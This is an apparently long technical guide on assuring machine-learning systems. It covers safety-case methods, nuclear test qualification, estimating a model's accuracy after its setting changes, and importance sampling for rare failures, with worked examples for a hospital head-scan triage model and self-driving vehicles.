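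Engineers can measure how much change a model tolerates, though nobody can prove in advance that its setting will stay the same. Paterson and colleagues describe adding simulated fog to images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then comparing that level of fog with the level expected on the road. For small changes to an image, mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing, but the methods can't yet handle many of the large networks used in industry. The group could gradually blur its scans until the model misses more than 4% of urgent findings, then count how many real scans are blurrier than that.

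AMLAS also requires a log of the assumptions behind the deployment and monitors to detect when they no longer hold. Some changes affect the requirements themselves. When hospitals began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers had to revisit their hazard analysis because the tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, which an ordinary accuracy score would count as a success.

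Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, recommend searching for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a claim, and recording the answer to each. For a learned sensor, they list doubts such as flawed test equipment, unrealistic simulations and test data that don't match the application, with possible remedies. But their only remedy for the difficulty of comparing and combining different performance measures is further research. An assurance case can show where the argument is weak without giving the approver an overall failure rate.

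Developers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, an emergency braking system and a tool that recommends sepsis treatment. Paterson and colleagues treat these studies as some evidence that engineers can apply the method. That evidence does not show whether the resulting systems perform as predicted.

### A prediction that failed: the Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, used data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to build a widely used model that predicts sepsis. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan independently evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an area under the curve of 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67%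 of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The two sets of figures came from different hospitals and years, and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently from Epic. The drop could therefore reflect unrepresentative data, poor labels or both, and the headline figures don't show which.

Epic has since changed the model. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 results therefore apply to an older version. Local training should make the training data more representative, but it also gives each hospital a different model, so a hospital can no longer rely on a test done elsewhere.

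### Divide the inputs into cells

Each of the three rows in the table combines very different scans. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same weighted sum to far smaller groups, which are cells in the space of all possible inputs.

The method relies on the observation that, in real image collections, images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, every input in a cell should have the same correct label. One labelled example then provides the label for the whole cell, so testers can generate thousands of variations within it without asking an expert about each. This would help the hospital group, whose main testing cost is establishing the ground truth.

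Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes:

1. They find that the closest points of different classes are about 0.004013 apart, so they cut the square, which has sides of length 1, into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. They estimate each cell's share of future inputs by smoothing the pattern of points already collected.
3. They run the model on random points in each cell and count the errors.
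4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share and add up the results.

The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, but the model got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong. If the test points came from the same distribution as future inputs, both figures estimate the same failure rate, and the gap between them is a reason for concern. Dong and colleagues instead take the lower error rates within cells as a sign that the model is robust to small changes.

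The cells without a labelled example may explain it. For those, the method takes the model's majority answer as correct, so a cell where the model is always wrong counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions. It's especially risky for rare failures, which are likely to lie where nobody has collected data. The 97.5% upper bound they report, 0.4899%, also seems too low. Their formula gives about 0.88% from the variance they list, unless that variance is really a standard deviation.

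Images produce an unmanageable number of cells. In a study of a simulated underwater robot, each image consisted of 196,608 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half would produce a cell count more than 59,000 digits long. Dong and colleagues instead compress each image to eight numbers to estimate how common it is, then test small neighbourhoods around a random selection of the available images. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out every region without an image. The neighbourhoods also contain only slight changes to individual pixels, whereas a new scanner can change the whole picture.

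Training a model to be robust to slight changes can make it less accurate. When Dong and colleagues trained a ground robot's sign detector to resist such changes, its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that this trade-off can make a system less reliable overall. A few dozen kinds of head scan, chosen with radiologists' help, would be a cruder division than cells, but the group could collect real examples of each kind.

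### How nuclear inspectors qualify their tests

Nuclear power stations use ultrasound and other non-destructive tests to look for cracks in their components. Inspectors rarely come across a dangerous crack, so they can't learn from experience alone whether a test would find one. In 1995, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) published a method for approving such tests, and utilities in many European countries have adopted it.

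Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, explain why trials alone are not enough. To show with 95% confidence that a test finds 95% of one type of defect, inspectors would need specimens containing 59 such defects and would have to find them all (the failure-free bound again). They would have to repeat this for every type of defect, and for some materials nobody can make realistic artificial cracks.

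ENIQ therefore combines practical trials with a *technical justification*, a written case that draws on physics, mathematical models, laboratory studies and field experience. In the latest edition of the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the justification is meant to show that a system that found the defects in the specimens would also have found the other possible defects. Specimens normally include the defects that experts judge hardest to detect. If physics shows that all other defects would give a stronger signal, a few successful trials can support a broad claim.

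An independent qualification body assesses the evidence. For blind trials, it hides the specimens' identification marks, locks the specimens away between sessions and supervises the inspectors throughout. If a system meets only some of the requirements, the body can state the limits on its certificate. A certificate for equipment and procedures can last indefinitely, but the operator must submit any technical change for assessment. The justification identifies the *essential parameters*, which are the features of the equipment, component and defects that significantly affect the result. The certificate is valid only while these stay within set ranges. ENIQ's rules on technical changes and essential parameters therefore address the last two links in the argument, that the system in use is the one tested and that the setting stays as described.

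Learned models fit this regime less easily, because physics may not predict which cases are hard for them. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore expects more experimental evidence and less physical reasoning. It suggests treating defects that were scarce in the training data as possible worst cases. The software must be frozen, and its developers must describe how independent the training, test and qualification data are. ENIQ normally prefers open trials for the procedure and blind trials for the people, but it recommends a single blind trial for a learned system. It concludes that even a model that only double-checks an inspector's work needs qualification, because the model's results could influence the inspector. The 2026 edition adds this guidance to ENIQ's list of recommended practices.

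ENIQ expects a qualified model's performance to carry over unchanged to real inspections. This is more plausible in a power station, where the operator specifies the component, equipment and procedure, than in a hospital, which can't specify its patients. ENIQ also relies on expert judgement. Gandossi and Simola note that it gives no explicit rule for weighing the justification against the trials, and they propose counting the justification as a number of extra trials in a Bayesian calculation.

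ENIQ recommends watching the false-alarm rate for early signs of trouble, which would be easy for the hospital group to do. Sound material is far more common than defects, so a model given unfamiliar data has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a defect. A model with the clearance figures quoted earlier would raise about 54 false alarms a week at the group. If a new scanner doubled that number, the change would be obvious within a week. If the same scanner doubled the miss rate from 1.6% to 3.2%, there would be only eight more misses a year, and the group might never learn of some of them.

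The warning can also fail. A scanner that produced fainter images might lower all the model's scores, so the model would raise fewer false alarms but miss more bleeds. The group should investigate a sudden fall in alarms as promptly as a rise.

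## Estimate accuracy in a new setting without labels

The forecast for the smaller hospitals used failure rates from the supplier's tests, and those rates may not hold on other scanners. The group can look more closely if the hospitals send it their recent scans. Running the model on all of them might take a day, but experts would need months to establish the correct answers. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, explain that teams often lack the correct answers in service, so they watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. Such a change is a reason to worry, but it can't be used on its own to determine how accurate the model now is.

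### Reweight the old cases

One approach is to adjust the old test results until the old cases resemble the new ones. The group has already done this for three broad kinds of scan, and the same idea works case by case:

estimated error rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · eᵢ, where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here eᵢ is 1 if the model got old case *i* wrong and 0 if it got it right. The weight w(x) is how many times more common inputs like x are in the new setting. In the forecast for the smaller hospitals, unfamiliar scanners produced 1% of the urgent test scans but 15% of those expected in service, so each of those test scans would get a weight of 15. Weighting the other two kinds of scan in the same way gives 4.45%, as before.

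When old and new scans differ in many ways at once, testers can train a second model to tell them apart, using equal numbers of each. If this model gives a scan an 80% chance of being new, that scan's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

This calculation assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs has changed but a given input is as likely as before to show a bleed. Every kind of new input must also appear among the old ones, because reweighting old cases cannot show how the system performs on a scanner that the supplier never tested. The alternative assumption is *label shift*, where bleeds have become more or less common but look the same as before. Testers then weight each old case by how much more or less common its correct answer has become.

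### Why every method needs an assumption

Unlabelled scans can't show which of these assumptions is true. Imagine a crude detector that flags any scan with a bright patch. At its old hospital, 100 of 1,000 scans had a patch, and 80 of those showed a bleed. Another 20 scans showed a bleed but no patch. At a new hospital, 240 of 1,000 scans have a patch. At least three explanations could account for the increase.

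| Explanation | Bleeds | Missed | False alarms | Error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches are more common but mean the same (covariate shift) | 209 | 17 | 48 | 6.5% | 8% |
| Bleeds are more common but look the same (label shift) | 280 | 56 | 16 | 7.2% | 20% |
| The new scanner creates false patches | 100 | 20 | 160 | 18% | 20% |

The detector's inputs and outputs are the same in all three cases, so no calculation from them can show whether its error rate is 6.5% or 18%.

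Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knew everything about the old setting and the exact distribution of new inputs could work out an arbitrary model's accuracy only if they could also work out how likely each answer is for each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new setting. Collecting more unlabelled scans doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, where more unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the mix of inputs but can't show how the labels arise.

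The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method may still work well on the changes that usually occur. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that tend to hold when the setting changes.

### Read the accuracy off the model's confidence

Most classifiers give each answer a probability, which can be read as the model's confidence. If a model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and its confidence matches its accuracy in the same way at every other level, its average confidence equals its overall accuracy. But models often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and average confidence then overestimates accuracy.

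Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence*, uses old labelled cases to choose a threshold *t*:

share of old cases with confidence below t = error rate on old cases

predicted error rate = share of new cases with confidence below t

Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 old scans wrong, and its 50 least confident answers are the ones with confidence below 0.70. If its confidence is below 0.70 on 120 of 1,000 new scans, the predicted error rate is 12%.

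Of the 50 least confident answers, perhaps 30 are wrong and 20 are right, while another 20 errors lie above the threshold. The method works because the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it, and it assumes that these numbers will also be equal in the new setting. If 70 of the 120 answers below the threshold on the new scans are wrong, and so are 50 above it, the forecast of 12% is exactly right. But if a scanner fault turns another 60 correct answers above the threshold into errors that are also above it, the true error rate is 18% and the forecast is still 12%.

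In Garg and colleagues' tests, the best version of the method was usually within about five percentage points of the true accuracy. Errors were larger when familiar categories included kinds of object that were not in the training data. On four such collections, the average error ranged from 7 to 18 points, compared with 22 to 32 for reweighting.

### Use the agreement between models

Two models can agree or disagree on a scan without anyone knowing the right answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on old and new data. For many changes of setting, the networks' accuracies on the new data lay close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the old data. The rate at which pairs of networks agreed followed almost the same line:

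Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the line straighter. Testers fit *a* and *b* to the agreement rates, which need no labels, and then apply them to a model's old accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of old scans and 69.1% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 81.6%. On the stretched scale, these pairs become the points (1.0, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.9), and the line through them has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A model that was 97.7% accurate on old scans has a stretched score of 2.0. Its estimated score on new scans is 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.3, which is an accuracy of 90.3%. A real estimate would use many more pairs.

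The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Testers can partly check this, because if the agreement rates don't form a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On eight datasets with a strong line, Baek and colleagues' more refined version of the method was wrong by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. On images of cancer tissue, where the line was weak, it was wrong by 5.5 points, against 11.9 for thresholded confidence. Even a strong line doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, since models trained on similar data may agree because they all make the same mistake.

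A hospital usually has only one model, but Baek and colleagues found that snapshots saved during a single training run could supply the pairs, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. The group would have to ask its supplier for those snapshots.

### How large the errors are

Two later comparisons tested these methods on images, and one also included online comments. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered 18 changes of setting and introduced FRAP, which compares the model's answers with a blend of its own predictions and those of a large general-purpose image model.

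Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, also measured how often an estimate erred on the safe side. They improved Dis², a method that deliberately looks for a bad case. Testers train a "critic" to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If the model gets 4% of old cases wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of old inputs and 12% of new ones, the bound on the new error rate is 4% + (12% − 1%), or 15%, plus an allowance for sampling. This assumes that the model's error rate rises no more from old inputs to new ones than its disagreement with the critic does. *ODD* changes the method by stopping the critic from disagreeing on new inputs that resemble old ones.

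| Method | Average error, Li and colleagues (points) | Average error, Mishra and Liu (points) | Estimates no higher than true accuracy, Mishra and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 13.8 | – | – |
| Two models' disagreement | 14.9 | – | – |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 10.9 | 10% |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 6.6 | 29% |
| FRAP | 6.5 | – | – |
| Dis² | – | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | – | 11.9 | 93% |

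Thresholded confidence gives fairly accurate estimates, but it overestimated the model's accuracy in about seven cases out of ten. An approver would often do better with a looser bound that usually holds. How often such a bound holds depends on how developers trained the model. For models trained to ignore the differences between old and new data, the bounds from Dis² and ODD held only about three-quarters of the time.

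FRAP's lead is small, and it was the most accurate method on only six of the 18 changes. When Li and colleagues replaced the general-purpose model's answers with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, so that model's knowledge seems to contribute little. Reweighting may be more accurate than its score suggests. Garg and colleagues had no information about what had changed, so they computed the weights from the model's confidence alone, whereas the hospital group would know the make of every scanner.

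### Estimate each situation separately

An average can hide a situation in which the model does badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. The method needs labelled outcomes, for example from shadow mode, but the situations themselves can often be counted without labels. With Herd and colleagues' usual settings, the estimated success rate after *r* successes and *s* failures is

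(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

CUBICS's estimate for each situation starts at one half and changes as evidence arrives. If the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations by their probabilities. For example, a failure with an 80% chance of having happened in fog and a 20% chance of having happened in rain adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record and 0.2 to the rain record. To estimate overall performance, CUBICS weights each situation by how often it occurs and keeps track of the uncertainty in each record.

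Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector that finds people in road images. It found 65% of them overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk, which gives an estimate of 6/24, or 25%. They treat this mainly as a gap in the data. But if the 22 people were independent cases, the true rate would probably be below 46%, which would mean the detector is worse in those conditions. Several of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken that conclusion.

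For the hospital group, the situations might be combinations of scanner make, blur and patient age. The number of combinations grows quickly, and many would contain almost no cases. Herd and colleagues had only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula still gives a success rate of one third, which comes entirely from the starting assumption. They also acknowledge that the overall estimate leaves out situations that nobody has met or thought of.

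### Correct automatic judgements with a few hundred labels

A few labels from the new setting remove much of the guesswork. Suppose the smaller hospitals send 10,000 scans, and a language model reads each patient's report and later notes to judge whether the triage model's mark was wrong. This automatic judge is cheap but makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small labelled sample to measure those mistakes and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator for an average:

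estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

The first sum covers the *N* unlabelled cases, and f is 1 if the judge says the mark was wrong. The second covers the *n* labelled cases, where y is 1 if experts say so. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 10,000 marks as wrong. Experts check 400 other scans, chosen at random from the same hospitals, and find 24 wrong marks. The judge flags 30 on those 400 scans, including 22 of the 24 wrong marks and eight that are correct. It therefore overstates the error rate by 6/400, or 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 6.5%, give or take 1.6 points. The 400 expert labels alone would give 6%, give or take 2.3 points. To get the narrower interval without the judge, experts would have to check about 800 scans.

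A poor judge can make the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which testers can set low if the judge is unreliable. But they have to estimate the best weight from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, this version improves on the labels alone only if the correlation between the judge and the experts exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400. The paper also shows that using the same labels to set the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

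*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead models how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. Limiting how bad the judge can be in the model makes the estimate steadier when labels are few, but adds a small bias.

### Rare failures remain out of sight

The group's claim allows the model to miss 4% of urgent scans, which is 0.04% of all scans. Even FRAP's average error of 6.5 points is more than 150 times that. If the model's miss rate rose tenfold at the new hospitals, from 1.6% to 16%, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.14 points, which none of these methods would reliably detect.

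The group also can't simply apply them to urgent scans, because it would need the missing labels to know which scans are urgent. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to the share of positive cases that a model finds. But 400 random scans would include only about four urgent ones, so experts would have almost nothing to correct the judge with.

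The most dangerous misses are also the hardest to detect. If a new type of scanner hides a bleed, the model may call the scan clear with 99% confidence, which is above the confidence threshold. Other models trained on similar scans may agree with it. If the radiologist also missed the bleed, the judge will find nothing wrong in the report.

A labelled sample with no disagreements can create false confidence. If the experts agreed with the judge on all 400 scans, the estimated variance of f − y would be zero, and the interval would shrink almost to nothing. But under the failure-free bound, the judge could still be wrong on up to 0.75% of scans, nearly 20 times the permitted share of missed urgent scans.

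Choosing carefully which scans experts label helps when estimating averages. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) send experts the cases a model is least certain about more often than others, and correct for the uneven selection by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be chosen. Experts are therefore least likely to see cases where the model is confident but wrong. Every case has a minimum chance of selection, so such errors can still turn up, but a single one could carry enough weight to change the estimate greatly.

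## Estimate rare failures by simulation

The estimates so far all rely on real scans, and the failures that matter most to the hospital group hardly ever appear among them. One scan in 10,000 shows the rare finding. If the model marks 1% of those scans as routine, it fails on one scan in a million. At 50,000 scans a year, the group would see such a failure about once in 20 years. If the group has software that generates realistic head scans with known findings, testers can produce the dangerous case whenever they want, and nobody has to label the scans to establish the ground truth.

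Testers use simulation to find failures and to estimate how often they will happen, two tasks that are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines them formally. Let x be everything that chance decides in one run, such as the wind or the movements of other drivers, and let p(x) be its probability. To find a failure, testers need a single x on which the system fails, preferably one with a high p(x), and an engineer can start a repair from that example. To estimate the failure rate, they have to add up p(x) over every x on which the system fails. However many examples a search finds, an approver can't get a rate from them without knowing how likely each one is and what the search left out.

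### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw each run from p(x) and count the failures, which statisticians call Monte Carlo simulation. If the true failure rate is μ and testers make n runs, the standard error as a fraction of μ is

relative error = √((1 − μ) / (nμ))

When the failure probability μ is small, the relative error of the estimate is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million runs.

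*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 plain runs of a commercial self-driving truck's software took 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years, or cost about $1.6 million at the cloud price quoted in the paper.

### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of those runs by making failures common and then correcting for having done so. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, and let q(x) be any other distribution from which testers could draw their runs. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

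μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). So testers can draw n runs from q and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)

The weights work like those applied to past decisions and old test cases in earlier sections, except that here the testers choose q. The average is correct for any q that gives nonzero probability to every x on which the system can fail.

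Suppose a tenth of the group's scans are blurred, and the model misses the rare finding in a tenth of blurred scans but never in sharp ones. The group could generate its scans in three ways.

| Scans generated | Share the model fails on | Weight of each failure | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday mix | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| Only scans with the rare finding | 1 in 100 | 1/10,000 | 9,900 |
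| Only blurred scans with the rare finding | 1 in 10 | 1/100,000 | 900 |

In the last row, 900 runs would produce about 90 failures, so the estimate would be 90/900 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. This is the ideal case, because every failure has the same weight and only the number of failures varies randomly.

The weights depend on how often the rare finding occurs, which the group takes from its own records. Five cases in one year are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 a year, so the simulated failure rate could be wrong by a factor of two or three even if the 10% error is calculated perfectly.

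### A precise answer that is far too low

Now suppose the model also misses the rare finding in 4% of sharp scans, for a reason nobody has noticed. The true failure rate is then 4.6 in a million. The testers believe blur is the problem, so 999 of every 1,000 scans they generate are blurred.

In 900 runs, the group has about a 96% chance of seeing no miss on a sharp scan. It would then report a failure rate of about one in a million, give or take 10%, which is less than a quarter of the true rate. In the other 4% of cases, a single miss on a sharp scan would have a weight of 0.09 and add 100 in a million to the estimate. The method is technically unbiased, because over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the true rate of 4.6 in a million, but the group would run the study only once.

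*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns that standard diagnostic checks don't reveal this error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that all the observed failures come from the region the testers already knew about, so the results look the same as if no other failures existed. In a numerical example in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), the estimate is almost always about 46% too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls the problem under-coverage.

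Spreading the runs more widely helps. If the testers had made half of their scans sharp, 900 runs would have included about 18 misses on sharp scans and 45 on blurred ones. Their estimate would have been close to 4.6 in a million, with a relative error of 18%, which is larger than that of the wrong estimate. Spreading the runs protects only against differences that the testers thought to include.

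Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead. They train a classifier on simulated runs to draw a boundary around all the failures and some successes, then estimate the chance that a run falls inside it. A crude classifier gives a loose but valid bound. The guarantee requires that making the conditions more severe never turns a failure into a success. A learned model may not meet this requirement. For example, it might miss a bleed in a slightly blurred scan but catch it in a very blurred one.

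*Subset simulation* divides the problem into stages instead. For a car, testers might first estimate how often it comes within two metres of another vehicle, then how often it comes within one metre in those runs, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance, the probability of a collision is one in a million. If the runs within each stage were independent, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, would estimate that probability with a 10% error. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques to test driving systems, but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables. Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, and such a measure may give no warning of a failure in which the car never detects a pedestrian.

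### Search for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a search program to find failures in simulation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. At each step of a simulated encounter, the program chooses the disturbances, such as the other aircraft's movements. It receives a reward for causing a near-collision, and a larger one if the disturbances that led to it were likely. Over many runs, it learns which choices earn more reward.

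The reward for likelihood keeps the search from returning useless answers, such as a crash that no software could prevent because an oncoming car swerved into your lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues also ran a version that looks for encounters in which the new system fails and its predecessor doesn't. After an update, the hospital group could use the same idea to look for scans that only the new version of its model misses. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence, since these methods generally can't prove that none exists.

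Warner and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to the commercial truck. In their scenario, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane while the search program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs, but in none of the 2,000 plain runs.

The search program chose the errors to cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not a failure rate. Changing the program's settings also moved the figure from 3% to 100% in preliminary runs with the same truck and scenario. The evidence about the rate comes from the plain runs, for which the failure-free bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That bound applies only to this scenario and to the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues set at the limit a sensor should meet instead of measuring them on a real one. In the NASA Ames Research Center slides *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis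 and Agogino (2023) warn more generally that probabilities may mislead when testers speed up the search for failures.

A large number of failures also doesn't mean a large number of faults. The stress test tended to find similar patterns of errors. A second method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors were more varied and far more likely to occur. Warner and colleagues blamed five of the collisions on the truck's planning software. In the other four, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

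Failures that have already been found can still help estimate the failure rate, because they suggest where to concentrate the runs. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a procedure that searches for the region where failures are likely, samples it heavily, and then computes a statistical bound on the failure probability. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), provides a bound that holds for a finite number of runs.

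### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

The best-known attempt to estimate a self-driving car's crash rate this way is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). It uses recordings of human drivers to build simulated traffic in which most cars behave as people do. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby car will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The weight of each run is the product, over all time steps, of the probability of each move in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. If the only change was to make one move 1,000 times more likely, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

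Weights formed by multiplying ratios over many steps can vary wildly, as they did for sequences of past driving decisions. Feng and colleagues limited this variation by altering the traffic at only a few moments, so that nearly all the ratios were one. They also trained the network only on critical moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps, because the uneventful ones obscured the useful information.

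In the basic experiment, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of runs in the altered traffic and 0.0000158% of runs in ordinary simulated traffic, so each crash had an average weight of about 1/20,000. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, plain simulation needed 190 million runs and the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

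Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results against 234 million plain runs, and the two agreed. At the crash rate they report, those runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed an error of about a quarter. They also found that when the network learned from the traffic it was controlling, crashes became much more common during training. The resulting test still underestimated the crash rate, so a sampler that causes more crashes doesn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate.

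They then tested a real car on two empty tracks, responding to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain testing would have taken more than 20 million track tests, too many for anyone to run to check those figures.

The same Michigan group has since tested a newer version of the open-source driving software used in those track tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The test also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one, the software got stuck after planning a new path when another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after hearing of it. However, the result is a weak test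 of importance sampling, because with crashes that frequent, plain simulation would have reached 30% precision in about 10,000 miles.

Liu and colleagues also tested the software on 14 set scenarios, as in a driving test, and it passed six. A Tesla passed all ten cases they tried on the track. Even if those ten had been a random sample of dangerous situations, the failure-free bound on the car's failure rate in such situations would be 26%.

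### Compare the simulator with the world

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the rate in their ordinary simulated traffic. Whether it also equals the rate on real roads depends on the simulator. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

One way to check a simulator is to have it estimate a rate that is already known. Liu and colleagues filled their simulated town with human-like drivers and counted 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. This is encouraging, but errors can cancel out and still give a correct total. The check also doesn't show how the simulated drivers would react to a self-driving car, because it only tests how they drive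 around each other.

Another check is to run the same situation in the simulator and in reality. Such paired runs can also reduce the amount of real testing. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a standard technique called control variates. Let F be a measurement from a real run, G the same measurement from its simulated twin, and G′ the measurement from additional simulated runs. With n pairs and k additional runs,

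estimate = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

This works like prediction-powered inference, with the simulator in place of the automatic judge. The simulated runs supply a precise average, and the pairs correct its bias. With the best choice of β, the variance is

variance = (Var(F)/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(n + k))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The table gives the number of real runs that would be equally precise, for 200 pairs and 1,800 additional simulated runs.

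| Correlation | Equivalent real runs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 |
| 0.6 | 296 |
| 0.9 | 738 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 |

A mediocre simulator adds almost nothing, and even a perfect one only makes each simulated run as good as a real one.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. For a car's average closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and 138 pairs with 781 additional simulated runs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real runs would. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed. They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs could then give an estimate as precise as 200 real runs would, but training the model had taken another 50 pairs.

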